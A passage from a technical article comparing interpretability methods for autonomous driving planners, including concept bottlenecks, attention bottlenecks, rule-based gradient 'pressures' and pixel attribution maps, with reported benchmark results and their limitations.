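| CLIP | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.22 | 8.97 |

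The concepts gave much better distance estimates. But when the network learned only to steer, its error with concepts was more than twenty times as high as with ResNet features. This makes sense, since a sentence can describe a car close ahead but can hardly specify a lane position to within a few centimetres. When the network learned both tasks together, concepts and ResNet features were about equal for steering, so how much the bottleneck reduces steering accuracy depends on the training setup.

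The past steering angles bypass the bottleneck, so the concept scores could seem to explain a command that they barely influenced. Pixel maps of networks that receive their own past commands can mislead in the same way.

### Sparser attention

Networks with built-in attention often spread it over everything that might matter. In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) reduced this spread in ChauffeurNet, a planner whose input is separate images of the road, the route, traffic lights and other road users, all drawn from a top-down view.

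Their attention module assigns a weight to each cell of a 50 by 50 grid. The network multiplies each cell's features by its weight and combines all the cells into one vector. Because this vector holds limited information, training leads the network to give more weight to the cells that matter most for the path. Lane geometry is hard to compress this way, so the network also receives it through a second route that bypasses the attention module.

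Ordinary attention gave vague maps and made the planned paths less accurate than those of the original ChauffeurNet. With the bottleneck, the maps were much sparser and the paths slightly more accurate. The maps also responded sensibly to some changes in the scene. For example, when Kim and Bansal removed the other vehicles, attention moved to a stop sign.

Some of this sparseness arises because the map doesn't cover the second route, so a lane edge could determine the path without being bright on the map. In other examples, the attention map did not highlight oncoming lanes at an intersection. Kim and Bansal could not tell whether the planner had not used these lanes or the attention weights had failed to show their influence. The design also needs separate images for roads and objects, which Kim and Bansal consider infeasible for camera images because roads and objects share the same pixels.

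### Rule pressures

Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that outputs explanations in terms of driving rules in *Learning to Explain While Planning*. It covers six requirements: avoiding collisions, staying in the lane, obeying the speed limit, respecting the car's physical limits, comfort and progress. For each one they define a cost Jᵢ, which is close to zero when the planned path X meets the requirement and grows as the path violates it. They first fine-tuned the planner to reduce these costs, then defined the pressure of rule i as

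gᵢ = √(‖∇Jᵢ‖² / D)

where ∇Jᵢ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the path and D is how many numbers describe the path. High pressure means that a small change to the path would change the cost a lot. This is still a gradient attribution, but it starts from a rule and ends at the path instead of the pixels.

Computing the gradients directly increases the time per planning step from 251 to 465 milliseconds. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network that estimates the pressures with no measurable delay. It identifies the same strongest rule as the exact calculation in about 71% of frames.

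On the hardest of three nuPlan test sets, the fine-tuned planner's overall score rose from 68.94 to 70.62 and its collision score from 86.95 to 92.10, while its progress score fell from 92.65 to 90.07. On another test set, the overall score fell from 82.70 to 81.37. The estimated pressures correlated only weakly with the matching risks later in the same simulated drive, at about 0.2 on average. Shuffling the pressures in time reduced the correlations to nearly zero, so the link is probably not due to chance.

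The exact pressures depend on the path, the scene and the cost formulas, but not on the planner's weights. Two planners that choose the same path for different reasons therefore get the same pressures. A rule can also disappear from the explanation when the planner follows it well. If the planner swerves far enough around a cyclist, the collision cost and its gradient are both close to zero, even if avoiding the cyclist was the only reason for the swerve. The pressures show which rules the finished plan comes close to breaking, which is useful for monitoring, but not why the planner chose that plan. Ye and colleagues leave tests that intervene on the planner to future work.

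### The case for pixel maps

None of these methods fully replaces a pixel map for an engineer with a finished camera-based network. CW-Net, the attention bottleneck and the rule pressures come from planners that receive detected objects and road data instead of camera images, and all three required changes to the network and additional training. The sparse autoencoder leaves the planner unchanged, but engineers have to train the autoencoder and interpret hundreds of features, and Motzkus and Bernhard used pixel maps to help with the interpretation.

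Pixel maps take little computation, and they require no changes to the network unless an engineer uses LRP with a reference value other than zero. Engineers can therefore compute them for thousands of frames and for every new version of a network.

This is often enough to find gross errors. Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from the output of iPad, their second planner, to its rear camera. Removing the camera's images did not change the planner's feature activity either, so the planner had apparently not learned to use this camera. Saturation could produce a zero gradient in a single frame, but is unlikely to do so in every frame.

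High attribution on the car's own bonnet or on a reflection would similarly be a reason to mask that region and measure the effect. The map doesn't show whether a brighter reflection would turn the car left or right, but that matters less here because an engineer can find out directly by running the network on the altered image.
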